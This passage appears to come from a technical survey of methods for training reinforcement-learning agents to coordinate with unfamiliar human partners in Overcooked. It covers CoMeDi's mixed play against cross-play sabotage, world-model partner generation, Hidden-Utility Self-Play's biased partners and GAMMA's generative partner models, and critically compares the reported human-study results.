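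Suppose the second agent in the two-pot kitchen makes a signal before choosing a pot. If its partner makes the same signal, it goes to the top pot, and otherwise it stands still. With $\lambda=0.5$, the possible second agents compare as follows:

| Second agent | Score with its copy | Score with the first agent | LIPO objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the top pot | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Uses the bottom pot | 8 | 0 | 8 |
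| Uses the top pot only after the signal | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The saboteur gets the highest value, because it keeps the better pot and still fails with the first agent. But it is nearly useless as a training partner, because people don't make the signal and don't give up when a partner fails to make it.

Loo and colleagues measured how common sabotage is in a game where two players have to meet at one of four landmarks. Agents could easily sabotage the game by leaving the playing area, which ended it immediately. With each method, the researchers trained eight agents one after another and paired every agent with the earlier ones. With LIPO, players left the area in 59% of these games on average. That average counts the first agent as zero because it had no earlier partner, and the average for the other seven is about 67%. Two of the eight agents sabotaged every game. Sabotage is harder to define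 in a kitchen, so this rate may not carry over to Overcooked.

### How mixed play removes the incentive

Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh's remedy is a third kind of training game, which they call mixed play. Their full method, CoMeDi, trains agents one at a time and keeps the earlier ones frozen. Each new agent plays three kinds of games:

1. In self-play, it plays with its copy and tries to score high.
2. In cross-play, it plays with the earlier agent it works with best and tries to score low.
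3. In mixed play, the game begins with actions that the program draws at random from self-play and cross-play. At a random timestep the program switches to self-play without notice, and only the reward after the switch counts. The agent tries to score high.

The objective is

$$S(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\lambda S(\pi_n,\pi^*)+w\,S_{\text{mixed}}(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible earlier agent and $w$ is the weight on mixed play. After a failed handshake, the new agent can no longer tell whether it should score low, because it may be in a mixed game that has already switched to self-play.

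Suppose every mixed game in the two-pot kitchen starts after a missed signal. The saboteur then stands still and earns nothing from mixed play, so its objective stays at 10. The honest bottom-pot agent gets $8+8w$, which is larger than 10 once $w$ exceeds 0.25. A second top-pot agent gets $5+10w$, which is larger than the bottom-pot agent's objective once $w$ exceeds 1.5. Training therefore produces saboteurs if there is too little mixed play and copies of the first agent if there is too much.

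Sarkar and colleagues saw both failures in a game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions and must move at every step. They score well by landing on the same position, and stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. After training a first agent, the researchers trained a second with different weights on mixed play:

| Mixed-play weight | Score with its copy (best is 2) | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
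|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0% | 24% |

An agent that scores perfectly with the first agent follows the same convention. The weight of 0.5 worked best. The resulting agent also did well with a hand-written partner that tends to go left, scoring 1.384 compared with the first agent's 0.384. In Loo's landmark game, CoMeDi reduced sabotage from 59% to 9%, though the eighth agent still sabotaged 57% of its games.

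### CoMeDi with 25 people

Sarkar's group used eight conventions in Overcooked's Coordination Ring, the first of which came from ordinary self-play. They then trained a final agent by self-play with an extra behavior-cloning term, so that it also learned to imitate all eight. This behavior cloning copies artificial agents and uses no human recordings.

The researchers tested four agents with 25 people. One agent came from the same procedure without mixed play, and another came from a population that received a bonus for choosing different actions in the same state.

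| Partner | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| CoMeDi without mixed play | 2.48 |
| Trained to differ in actions | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

CoMeDi did better than each of the other agents ($p<.001$), and people rated it highest on every question. Its lead over the expert human was barely significant ($p=.045$). The two versions of CoMeDi differ only in the weight on mixed play, which makes the comparison between them the most informative. Incompatibility alone added little to the self-play score, and most of the gain appeared once the researchers prevented sabotage. The study did not include Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training or a clone-trained agent, so its results don't show how CoMeDi compares with them.

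Sarkar and colleagues also checked which conventions people followed. They took 5,000 situations from the games between people and the CoMeDi agent and trained a classifier to match each one to a convention. It made a confident match in 2,349 of them. Half of these matched the self-play convention, a quarter matched the third convention and 15% matched the eighth. Three of the eight conventions were never the best match. The self-play convention was the most frequent one for 20 people, the eighth for three and the third for two.

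The search for incompatible conventions found some that people use and several that they don't. The plain self-play agent scored only 2.08, which is surprising because 20 of the 25 people mostly followed its convention. But nobody followed a single convention throughout, and the self-play agent may have failed whenever a person departed from the agent's convention, for lack of practice in such situations.

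A later comparison was less favorable to both methods. Zhang and colleagues had 73 people play in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and the maximum-entropy and CoMeDi agents both scored significantly lower than an agent trained with varied partners in many different kitchens.

### Generating partners with a learned simulator

Training incompatible partners takes many games, because each new agent has to play with all the earlier ones to find out which it works with best. When seven agents already exist, LIPO needs seven times as many games for each update as ordinary self-play, and CoMeDi needs eight times as many. Loo and colleagues reduce the number of real games by training a world model, a network that learns to predict the next state and reward from the current state and both players' actions. New agents can then practice mostly in games it simulates.

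The XPM-WM method trains the world model together with a first self-play agent. This takes 20 million to 80 million timesteps of real play, depending on the kitchen, and each later agent needs only 2 million to 6 million more. XPM-WM also doesn't need separate mixed-play games, because the world model can start a simulated game from any state. The researchers start some of the simulated self-play games from states that the agents reached in cross-play, so an agent has to cooperate from those states too. In the landmark game, where the researchers could calculate the dynamics exactly instead of learning them, starting games this way reduced sabotage to about 1%.

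By LIPO's standard, the populations that XPM-WM produced in Overcooked were also the most diverse. These are the average numbers of soups delivered over the five layouts:

| Method | Agents with their own copies | Agents with each other |
|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 8.95 | 1.32 |
| CoMeDi | 9.35 | 2.80 |
| XPM-WM | 12.36 | 0.42 |

Loo's group then trained a final agent with each population and had 40 people play 20 games each, with the kitchens and agents in random order. All three agents earned similar scores with people, so the larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores had made no clear difference.

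The LIPO agent did about as well as the CoMeDi agent, even though Sarkar's group had found a large benefit from preventing sabotage. One possible reason is that the final agents learned differently. Sarkar's agent imitated its partners, so it may have picked up their handshakes. Loo's agent trained with its partners by reinforcement learning and had a memory, so it could learn to keep cooking when a partner stopped cooperating.

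The researchers also compared people who differed in how often they plated soup, how often they fetched onions and how much they moved. The XPM-WM agent's score varied less than the other agents' with plating and movement but more with onion fetching, although the researchers concluded that it varied least with these habits. World models don't suit every method. When Loo's group used one to train a maximum-entropy population, the final agent delivered an average of 3.38 soups with new artificial partners, compared with 6.25 without the world model. They suspect that small prediction errors accumulated in the entropy bonus.

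### When the most diverse population did worst

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested the link between diversity and coordination more directly, in a paper in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). They built a population with a quality-diversity algorithm, which searches for the best solution of each kind. They sorted teams by three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put in pots. Each count had ten levels, which made a grid of 1,000 cells, and the algorithm searched for the highest-scoring team for each cell.

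They compared this population with four others, including one whose agents had trained on randomly chosen rewards for subtasks. For each population, they trained a final agent with a memory and tested it in six kitchens with artificial partners it had not trained with. In the table, task diversity measures how much the agents differed in the subtasks they did, and skill diversity measures how much their scores varied.

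| Training population | Skill diversity | Task diversity | Effect of swapping partners | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Trajectory Diversity | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Random subtask rewards | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality-diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

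The quality-diversity population had by far the greatest task diversity, but its agent coordinated worst. Hedayatian and colleagues attribute this to how little the final agent learned about its partners. They measured this learning by replacing the partner halfway through a game with another from the training population. An agent that has been adjusting to its first partner should do worse after the swap, because what it has learned no longer applies. The agent from the quality-diversity population did no worse, so it had probably settled on one way of playing with every partner, and variety only helps if the agent learns to respond to it. Knott's group had suspected something similar when training with 20 varied planners usually brought no benefit.

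But the evidence for this explanation is thin. The effect of swapping partners had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score, but there were only five populations. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would occur about 12% of the time. The populations also differed in other ways. The quality-diversity population varied little in skill, while the other methods had included weaker checkpoints. Leaving out such checkpoints had badly hurt Fictitious Co-Play, so their absence could explain much of the poor result here. All the quality-diversity agents also started from the same trained network, and the search changed only its last layer.

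Among the other four populations, the one with the greatest task diversity did best. This doesn't show that diversity helped, because the researchers tested every agent with partners that had also trained on random subtask rewards. The experiment shows that a high diversity score doesn't guarantee a good training population, but it can't show that diversity itself is harmful.

### Describing different partners in words

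*PopGen* treats players as different if a person would say they play differently. A language model first writes many short descriptions of possible players, such as a cook who specializes in getting onions into the pot. It then selects the best descriptions and writes a program to play as each one describes. A second model checks whether the program's play fits the description. If it doesn't, a third model suggests corrections, and the process repeats. The researchers measure a population's diversity by how much its descriptions differ in meaning, using numerical representations of the text.

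The descriptions are judged for quality by asking whether a real player might plausibly play that way. The answer is a rough substitute for $p(\pi_{\text{new}})$, the probability that LIPO and CoMeDi leave out. This estimate comes from a language model trained on human writing, so the method uses information about people even though it needs no recordings of them.

In one Overcooked kitchen, the researchers trained agents with between one and eight different players, repeating players where necessary to fill eight places. With one or two different players, every agent failed almost completely with at least one of four test partners. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult partner rose to as much as 39. Diversity and the average score both leveled off at about four different players. Unlike in Hedayatian's experiment, more variety helped, but only until the population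 covered the main roles in the kitchen.

The agent trained with *PopGen*'s players averaged 121 points with the test partners, compared with 86 for CoMeDi and 34 for Maximum Entropy Population training. The scores varied so much between training runs that the lead over CoMeDi is uncertain, and CoMeDi did much better with the two partners that only fetched dishes and served soup. The test partners were hand-written programs that mostly stuck to one role, like many of the players *PopGen* generates. The researchers did not test their agents with people, who change roles during a game and may not fit any short description.

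## Partners with biased goals

Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training and CoMeDi all train their partners to score well in the game, whatever else they reward. But a person may always want to handle the plates, even if this lowers the score, and these partners are unlikely to play that way. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Chao Yu, Jiaxuan Gao and six colleagues propose Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), which gives each training partner its own reward.

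The example of a Fictitious Co-Play agent that spoils a person's tomato soup comes from Distant Tomato, a kitchen designed to show the problem. Onion soup and tomato soup each earn 20 points there, and a soup that mixes the two ingredients earns nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are much farther away.

### The hidden-utility Markov game

A hidden-utility Markov game is a two-player game with two reward functions:

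$$\langle\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},T,R_t,R_w\rangle$$

The first three parts are the usual states, actions and transition function. The task reward $R_t$ is the game's ordinary score. One player, with policy $\pi_a$, maximizes it. The other player, with policy $\pi_w$, maximizes the hidden reward $R_w$, which only that player can see. If $S(\pi_a,\pi_w\mid R)$ is the return measured with reward $R$, a solution is an equilibrium $(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*)$:

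$$S(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*\mid R_t)\ge S(\pi_a,\pi_w^*\mid R_t)\quad\text{for every }\pi_a$$

$$S(\pi_a^*,\pi_w^*\mid R_w)\ge S(\pi_a^*,\pi_w\mid R_w)\quad\text{for every }\pi_w$$

Suppose the partner in the two-pot kitchen has a hidden reward of 1 for using the bottom pot and 0 for the top one. The partner always goes to the bottom pot, so the agent does best by joining it there and earning 8. That pair of policies is a solution, although the two could earn 10 at the top pot.

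Yu and colleagues prove that any policy that depends only on the current state is part of a solution for some hidden reward. This claim is trivial as stated, because a hidden reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good for the partner, but their proof shows something stronger by adding an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$. The partner's best policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the hidden return it can expect after that action. We can therefore work backward from a person's choices to a reward. If someone uses the top pot 40% of the time and the bottom pot 60%, the bottom pot must be worth $\alpha\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about $0.41\alpha$, more to them.

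They also prove that, for some distribution of hidden rewards, an agent trained with the resulting partners does almost as well with people as any agent could, but the proof doesn't show how to find that distribution. A reward that can differ for every state and action is as complicated as the policy it explains, so the practical method needs a much simpler kind of reward.

### From event weights to a trained agent

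HSP uses rewards that depend only on a short list of game events:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a_1,a_2)$$

The feature $\phi_j$ records whether event $j$ happens at that timestep, and the weight $w_j$ is the bonus or penalty for it. For the three original kitchens in the study, the researchers chose these events and weights:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −10, 0, 10 |
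| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
| Picking up a finished soup | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| Share of the game's own reward | 0, 1 |

This makes 216 possible partners. In 16 of them no weight is positive, so the partner can do no better than stand still. Training has five steps:

1. Draw 36 sets of weights at random.
2. For each set, train two policies together by reinforcement learning, one on the hidden reward and the other on the game's score. Only the first of them, the biased partner, is a candidate for the population.
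3. Count how often each event happens in each pair's games, and keep 18 biased partners whose counts differ widely.
4. Add 18 partners trained on the game's score, namely three checkpoints from each of six maximum-entropy agents.
5. Train the final agent on the game's score for 100 million timesteps, with partners drawn at random from these 36. The agent has a memory.

The third step is there because different weights often produce the same behavior. Doubling every weight, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. If $n_k^{(i)}$ is the average number of times event $k$ happens with partner $i$, the diversity of a set $G$ of partners is

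$$D(G)=\sum_{i,j\in G}\sum_k c_k\left|n_k^{(i)}-n_k^{(j)}\right|$$

where $c_k$ is 1 divided by the largest count of event $k$, so that common events don't drown out rare ones. Suppose one partner's games contain 30 onion placements and no dish pickups, a second partner's contain 28 and none, and a third's contain 3 and 10. The first two differ by only 0.07, while the first and third differ by 1.9. The program starts with a random partner and keeps adding whichever one raises the diversity most, so here it would choose the third partner before the second.

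The biased partners behave so differently from one another that a small batch of games is a poor guide to improving the agent. Yu's group ran 300 games in parallel. With 50 or 100, training became unstable and broke down in three of the five kitchens.

### A partner that loads pots but won't deliver

A partner might earn 10 for putting an onion in a pot, lose 10 for delivering a soup, and get no share of the game's reward, with events counting only when the partner performs them. Filling a pot earns 30, but a full pot takes no more onions, so the partner earns nothing further there until someone removes the soup. If the agent doesn't remove it, the partner's best plan is to fetch a dish, empty the pot and leave the soup on a counter.

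Suppose the partner also receives the game's shared reward, which is 20 for each soup that either player serves. It then earns $20-10=10$ for delivering a soup, so it will deliver if the agent doesn't. It still does better when the agent delivers, because it gets the full 20. The penalty therefore gives this partner only a mild preference for leaving deliveries to the agent, whereas a partner without the shared reward refuses to deliver at all.

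If its partner never delivers soups, the agent has to take over the dishes and deliveries. Suppose a kitchen has two pots and the partner adds an onion every 8 timesteps, filling a pot every 24. If the agent is waiting with a dish each time a soup is ready, the pair can serve about 15 soups in a 400-timestep game, for 300 points. An agent that also fetches onions and relies on its partner to deliver scores nothing with a partner that never does.

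But the agent can't always take the dishes. Another partner may have a bonus for dishes and a penalty for putting onions in pots, so the agent has to load the pots itself. Both games start in the same state, so the agent needs to watch what its partner does. A partner that walks past a finished soup to fetch another onion probably won't deliver it.

### Results with scripted partners

Yu and colleagues compared HSP with their own versions of Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy Population training and Trajectory Diversity, each with a population of 36. They ran the comparison in Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit and two new kitchens with tomatoes, Distant Tomato and Many Orders. They didn't train an agent with a behavior-cloned human model.

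Some of the test partners were hand-written programs with a strong preference. One kind only puts ingredients in pots, another keeps leaving onions or dishes on counters, and a third divides its time between filling pots and delivering. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Scripted partner | Best of the other three agents | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots | 334.8 | 376.8 |
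| Asymmetric Advantages | Puts onions in pots and delivers | 298.5 | 300.1 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves onions on counters | 124.0 | 121.2 |
| Coordination Ring | Leaves dishes on counters | 107.3 | 115.4 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves onions on counters | 88.9 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit | Leaves dishes on counters | 57.2 | 78.5 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato | Puts tomatoes in pots and delivers | 180.4 | 234.6 |
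| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots | 282.6 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders | Puts tomatoes in pots and delivers | 329.1 | 324.5 |

In the first row, which is close to the worked example, HSP gained about two soups per game. Its advantage was generally smaller when the partner also delivered. The scripted partners weren't copies of the training partners, since their event counts differed, but event weights describe preferences like theirs well.

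The huge gain in Distant Tomato is harder to interpret because the researchers also rewarded the final agent for helping with tomato soup. The agent received 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't already carrying one, and 5 for adding a tomato where it belonged. Such extra rewards shrank to zero during training in the other kitchens, but fell only by half in this one. The paper lists the same rewards for all the methods, but an agent whose partners cook only onions has little chance to earn the tomato rewards, so the gain reflects both these rewards and the biased partners.

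With human proxies, HSP was ahead only in Asymmetric Advantages, where it scored 300 from one position and the maximum-entropy agent scored 292. The new version of Fictitious Co-Play scored 283, twice the best published result of 141, so careful implementation mattered far more than the choice of method.

The researchers also varied the population. These are the scores with the human proxies, averaged over both starting positions:

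| Population | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 selected biased partners and 18 maximum-entropy partners | 258.7 | 160.3 | 107.0 |
| All 36 biased partners | 264.1 | 157.6 | 97.2 |
| All 36 biased partners and 18 maximum-entropy partners | 260.3 | 138.9 | 84.4 |

Yu's group concludes from the last row that near-duplicate partners hurt the agent. But the population in the middle row has the same duplicates and did much better in two kitchens. Adding the maximum-entropy partners helped only after selection, and the paper doesn't explain why.

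### Sixty people in five kitchens

For the study with people, the researchers recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30 and assigned 12 to each kitchen. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. The volunteers first played freely with all four agents, for as long as they liked, and ranked them by helpfulness. They then played 24 games, six with each agent, and tried to score as high as possible.

In free play, people clearly preferred HSP in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they ranked the maximum-entropy agent higher. Free play encourages people to try odd things, which suits an agent that trained with odd partners. Yu and colleagues consider these rankings more important than the scores, because a biased person may not be trying to score well.

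The scoring games gave these averages:

| Kitchen | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory Diversity | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

With only 12 people per kitchen, differences of a few points mean little, but the gains in Counter Circuit and Many Orders are large. In Counter Circuit, HSP was the only agent that passed onions over the counter from both starting positions, although according to the project website, it tended to walk from the bottom position to the top after passing three. In Many Orders, it collected an average of 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, while the other agents mostly ignored that pot and collected about two or fewer.

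HSP had the lowest average score in Distant Tomato, the kitchen built to show its advantage, though the scores vary too much to say that it was worse. It was the only agent that ever added tomatoes to a pot of tomatoes, which it did 1.4 times per game, and it spoiled fewer soups than the others. But HSP has little chance to help when people can set aside their bias for the sake of the score. People who want a high score have good reason to cook onion soup, and with them HSP did about as well as the other agents.

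*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later study by another group, found a similar pattern in tests of seven agents with 145 people in two kitchens. Of the five agents it ranks, HSP came first in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring, behind the maximum-entropy and Fictitious Co-Play agents.

### What event weights can and can't express

Event weights are a good way to describe which jobs a person likes or avoids. They can also produce behavior that has no weight of its own. For example, a partner with a bonus for taking onions and a penalty for putting them in pots has to leave them on a counter before it can take more. The agent may have learned to pass onions in Counter Circuit by training with such partners, since none of the weights there involve counters.

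However, the list has no event for the direction someone walks. Right of way is the main difficulty in Coordination Ring, where HSP did no better with people than the maximum-entropy agent. But participants said that HSP made way for them there, so the agent had learned some of this skill anyway.

Reward weights describe what a partner prefers, so they represent slowness badly. A bonus for standing still produces a partner that chooses to wait, but a slow person is trying to act and reacts late. Yu's group instead slowed the agent down by inserting seven idle steps before each of its actions, because people in earlier trials disliked a much faster partner and could contribute little to the score.

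Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, build slowness into the partners instead. Their partners pursue the game's normal reward but see the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late, take about 70 milliseconds more to press a key, and miss small changes in speed and angle. The researchers rejected reward weights because using them "encodes designer bias" and pushes partners into artificial niches. In a spacecraft-landing game where one player controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, they report preliminary evidence that such partners play more like people than unconstrained agents do. They have not yet tested the resulting agents with people.

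Confused people behave differently from partners with biased goals. In the tomato kitchens, some biased partners receive a bonus for an ingredient that makes a soup worthless, so they ruin soups whenever they can. A confused person ruins one only occasionally, and stops after noticing that the soup earned nothing. The biased partners have no memory and their weights never change, so they can't learn from a mistake or get used to the agent. The proof that a hidden reward can represent any policy also covers only people who don't adapt.

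### How much the designer supplies

HSP needs no recordings, but it relies on someone who knows the game well. For the tomato kitchens, the researchers added events that depend on the best reward a pot can still produce, which a program has to calculate after every placement. They also chose weights that favored the preference they wanted to study. In Distant Tomato, the weight for taking a tomato is 0, 10 or 20, while the weight for taking an onion is −5, 0 or 5. Two-thirds of the random draws therefore reward taking a tomato, and none penalize it.

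Other researchers who use event weights have had to make similar choices. *CooT* (2025) changes the rewards from kitchen to kitchen, and rewards picking up onions or dishes in a kitchen where the biased partner can't deliver soup. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reuses an existing list for Overcooked but needs a new one for a second cooking game. Wang and colleagues use event weights to create test partners. To discourage sabotage and very unusual behavior, they give every partner at least a tenth of the game's reward, allow at most three weighted events, and discard partners that can't complete a single delivery with an agent trained for them. They acknowledge that the events take careful work to design, that no list is likely to be complete, and that the resulting partners may not represent real ones.

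Even a good list controls behavior only indirectly, as the partner penalized for delivering shows. *PopGen* compared two kinds of partners, programs written by a language model and agents trained on rewards written by a language model. The programs followed their descriptions more faithfully and produced better final agents.

The designer must also decide how common each bias should be. HSP draws each weight from its list with equal probability, so how often a bias appears in training depends on the list, not on how often people have it. LIPO and CoMeDi also don't account for how common a bias is among people. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the distribution of rewards from human data, but this would require the recordings that their method was designed to avoid.

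## Generative models of partners, trained on human or simulated play

Hidden-Utility Self-Play and the diversity methods each produce a finite list of partners. Liang and colleagues replace the list with a generative model, a network that learns from recorded games and can produce any number of new players like those in the recordings. Their method, Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation (GAMMA), can learn from games between people, between artificial agents, or both.

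### Turning a game into a style

A single clone blends all the players it imitates into one. GAMMA gives the clone an extra input, a list of 16 numbers called $z$, which stands for a player's style. The recordings don't come with labels for style, so the network has to work out its own. It does this with a variational autoencoder, which has two parts:

- The encoder $q_\phi(z\mid\tau)$ reads a recorded game $\tau$ and estimates the player's style. Its output is a normal distribution over $z$, with a mean and a spread, because a game rarely settles the question completely.
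- The decoder $p_\theta(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})$ receives a style and everything the player has seen and done so far, and predicts the player's next action.

Ideally, training would maximize the probability of the recorded actions averaged over every possible $z$, but that takes too much computation. The autoencoder instead maximizes a quantity called the evidence lower bound, which can never exceed the logarithm of that probability. Written as a loss to minimize, with a weight $\beta$ on the second term, it is

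$$L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid\tau)}\Big[-\sum_t\log p_\theta(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\Big]$$

(The GAMMA paper prints the two terms with the same sign before the logarithm is negated, which appears to be a misprint.) The first term is the behavior-cloning loss with $z$ as an added input. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution for this game is from a standard normal distribution. It penalizes encoding information about style and keeps the styles of all the recorded games close together around zero. A random draw from the standard normal distribution is then likely to be a style that the decoder can play.

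Suppose again that in the two-pot kitchen, four people in ten always use the top pot and six always use the bottom. A single clone that blends the two types has a loss of about 0.67 per choice, or 6.7 over ten choices. The autoencoder can give top-pot players a positive $z$ and bottom-pot players a negative one. The decoder then predicts all ten choices almost perfectly, and the second term adds at least $0.67\beta$ for encoding the player's type, once for all ten choices. Each new draw of $z$ produces a partner who sticks to one pot, as every real player does, so GAMMA in effect does behavior cloning for many kinds of player at once.

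If the weight $\beta$ is too large, the decoder ignores $z$ and infers the player's type from the history. If it is too small, the styles spread out, and a random draw may land in a gap between them that training did not cover. Liang's group raised $\beta$ gradually during training and kept the version of the model whose divergence was close to a target value.

### Training with a new partner every game

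Once the autoencoder is ready, the program draws a new $z$ for each training game, and the decoder plays the whole game in that style. Call this partner $\mu_z$. The agent learns by PPO, the same reinforcement learning method as in 2019, and maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\big[S(\pi,\mu_z)\big]$$

This objective is the same as Fictitious Co-Play's, but with an unlimited supply of partners instead of 96 fixed ones. The agent isn't given $z$, but it has a memory and can adjust to what its partner does. In preliminary experiments, the researchers gave the agent its partner's $z$. It learned faster at first, but its performance later fell, which they attribute to overfitting to the encoder.

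Liang and colleagues argue that the decoder can cover more of the ways people play by producing partners whose styles fall between the recorded ones or combine them. This helps only if the styles in between make sense. In the two-pot kitchen, a $z$ halfway between the two types would probably give a player who picks pots at random, which is useful to practice with but doesn't follow a new convention.

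### Shifting the draws toward people

If the autoencoder has learned from artificial agents, the draws reflect how often those agents play in each style. Human-adaptive sampling uses a small set of human games $\mathcal{D}_h$ to correct this. The encoder reads each game, and the program averages the resulting styles:

$$\bar z=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}_h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z\mid\tau)}[z]$$

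The training partners then come from $\mathcal{N}(\bar z,I)$ instead of $\mathcal{N}(0,I)$.

In the two-pot kitchen, suppose $z$ is a single number and the artificial agents are split evenly between the pots. An agent that must choose before its partner's choice is visible does best with the top pot, which earns 5 on average compared with 4. The encoder then processes some human games in which 40% of players use the top pot. If the average style is 0.8 for a top-pot player and −0.8 for a bottom-pot player, then $\bar z=0.4\times0.8-0.6\times0.8=-0.16$. About 43.6% of draws from the shifted distribution are positive, so the top pot now earns 4.36 and the bottom pot 4.51. The agent switches to the bottom pot, which is also the better choice with real people.

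The shift moves the center of the distribution but leaves its width unchanged, so the agent still practices with a broad range of partners. It works less well if people fall into groups with very different styles, since the average may not match anyone's style.

Liang's group also continues training the autoencoder on the human games. *Optimal Behavior Prior* similarly uses recordings to correct artificial play. In early experiments by Liang's group, adjusting only the decoder worked in both kitchens, but adjusting the encoder as well gave weak results in the harder one. The researchers suspected overfitting, and a larger $\beta$ largely solved the problem in simulation.

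### Nine agents and 80 people

For their human study, Liang and colleagues recruited 80 participants through Prolific, about half of whom described themselves as Overcooked novices. The participants played one-minute games with nine kinds of agent in random order and rated each agent afterwards. Each kind had five copies, trained from different random seeds, so the results don't depend on a single training run.

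The games took place in Counter Circuit and in a new, harder kitchen called Multi-strategy Counter. The new kitchen is based on Counter Circuit but has tomatoes as well as onions, and a cook who adds the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The agent therefore has to work out which soup the person is making. These are the average scores:

| Agent | Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
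|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | Artificial agents | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play with GAMMA | Artificial agents | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | Artificial agents | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| CoMeDi with GAMMA | Artificial agents | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | Artificial agents | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Maximum entropy with GAMMA | Artificial agents | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone-trained | Human recordings | 53.5 | 85.3 |
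| GAMMA on human recordings | Human recordings | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA with human-adaptive sampling | Both | 91.1 | 93.1 |

With artificial data, GAMMA raised the score in all six comparisons. Five of the gains were statistically significant, and the exception was the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit ($p=.64$). Both methods used the same artificial agents for training, so the gains come from how GAMMA used them.

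GAMMA couldn't make up for a poor population, though. In Multi-strategy Counter, the CoMeDi agents never learned to use tomatoes. The autoencoder was trained only on their games, so the final agent didn't learn to use tomatoes either and scored just 34.7 with people.

Human recordings alone were also a weak basis for GAMMA. Replacing the ordinary clone with an autoencoder trained on the same recordings raised scores by about 6 points in Counter Circuit ($p=.010$) and lowered them by about 8 in the harder kitchen ($p=.075$). A few dozen games are probably too few for a network to learn many different styles from scratch. People still rated the agent trained with the autoencoder more favorably than the clone-trained one in the harder kitchen.

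Human-adaptive sampling had the highest score in both kitchens. The paper claims it beat the best competing methods by 60% and 43%, but the paper's table shows much smaller leads. In Counter Circuit, the agent scored 20% more than the maximum-entropy agent. In Multi-strategy Counter, it scored 9% more than the clone-trained agent, a difference that was not significant ($p=.43$).

This agent outscored the GAMMA agent trained on the maximum-entropy population alone by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and 4.8 in Multi-strategy Counter, which is the most direct measure of what the human games contributed. The paper doesn't test whether these differences are statistically significant. Judging from the published standard errors, the gain in Counter Circuit is about 2.8 times its standard error and probably real, while the gain in Multi-strategy Counter, the harder kitchen, is only 1.2 times and could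 easily be chance.

### Why human data did better than in 2021

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues found that people scored higher with a Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a clone-trained one. In Liang's study, however, the clone-trained agent scored twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in Counter Circuit and about two and a half times as much in Multi-strategy Counter, the harder kitchen. There it also did better than the agents trained directly with the CoMeDi and maximum-entropy populations.

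One possible reason is the amount of data. For Counter Circuit, Liang's group used the 2019 recordings, which contain about 18,000 timesteps, three times as many as Strouse's group had per kitchen. For Multi-strategy Counter, they report collecting 38 games of about 400 timesteps, or roughly 15,000 in total, but another appendix of the paper lists only 11 games for training, which would be about 4,400 timesteps. More recordings should give a better clone, and they may well have helped here. However, data alone can't explain why the clone-trained agent lost to the maximum-entropy agent in Counter Circuit and beat it in Multi-strategy Counter, where the researchers had less human play, at least going by the 38 games.

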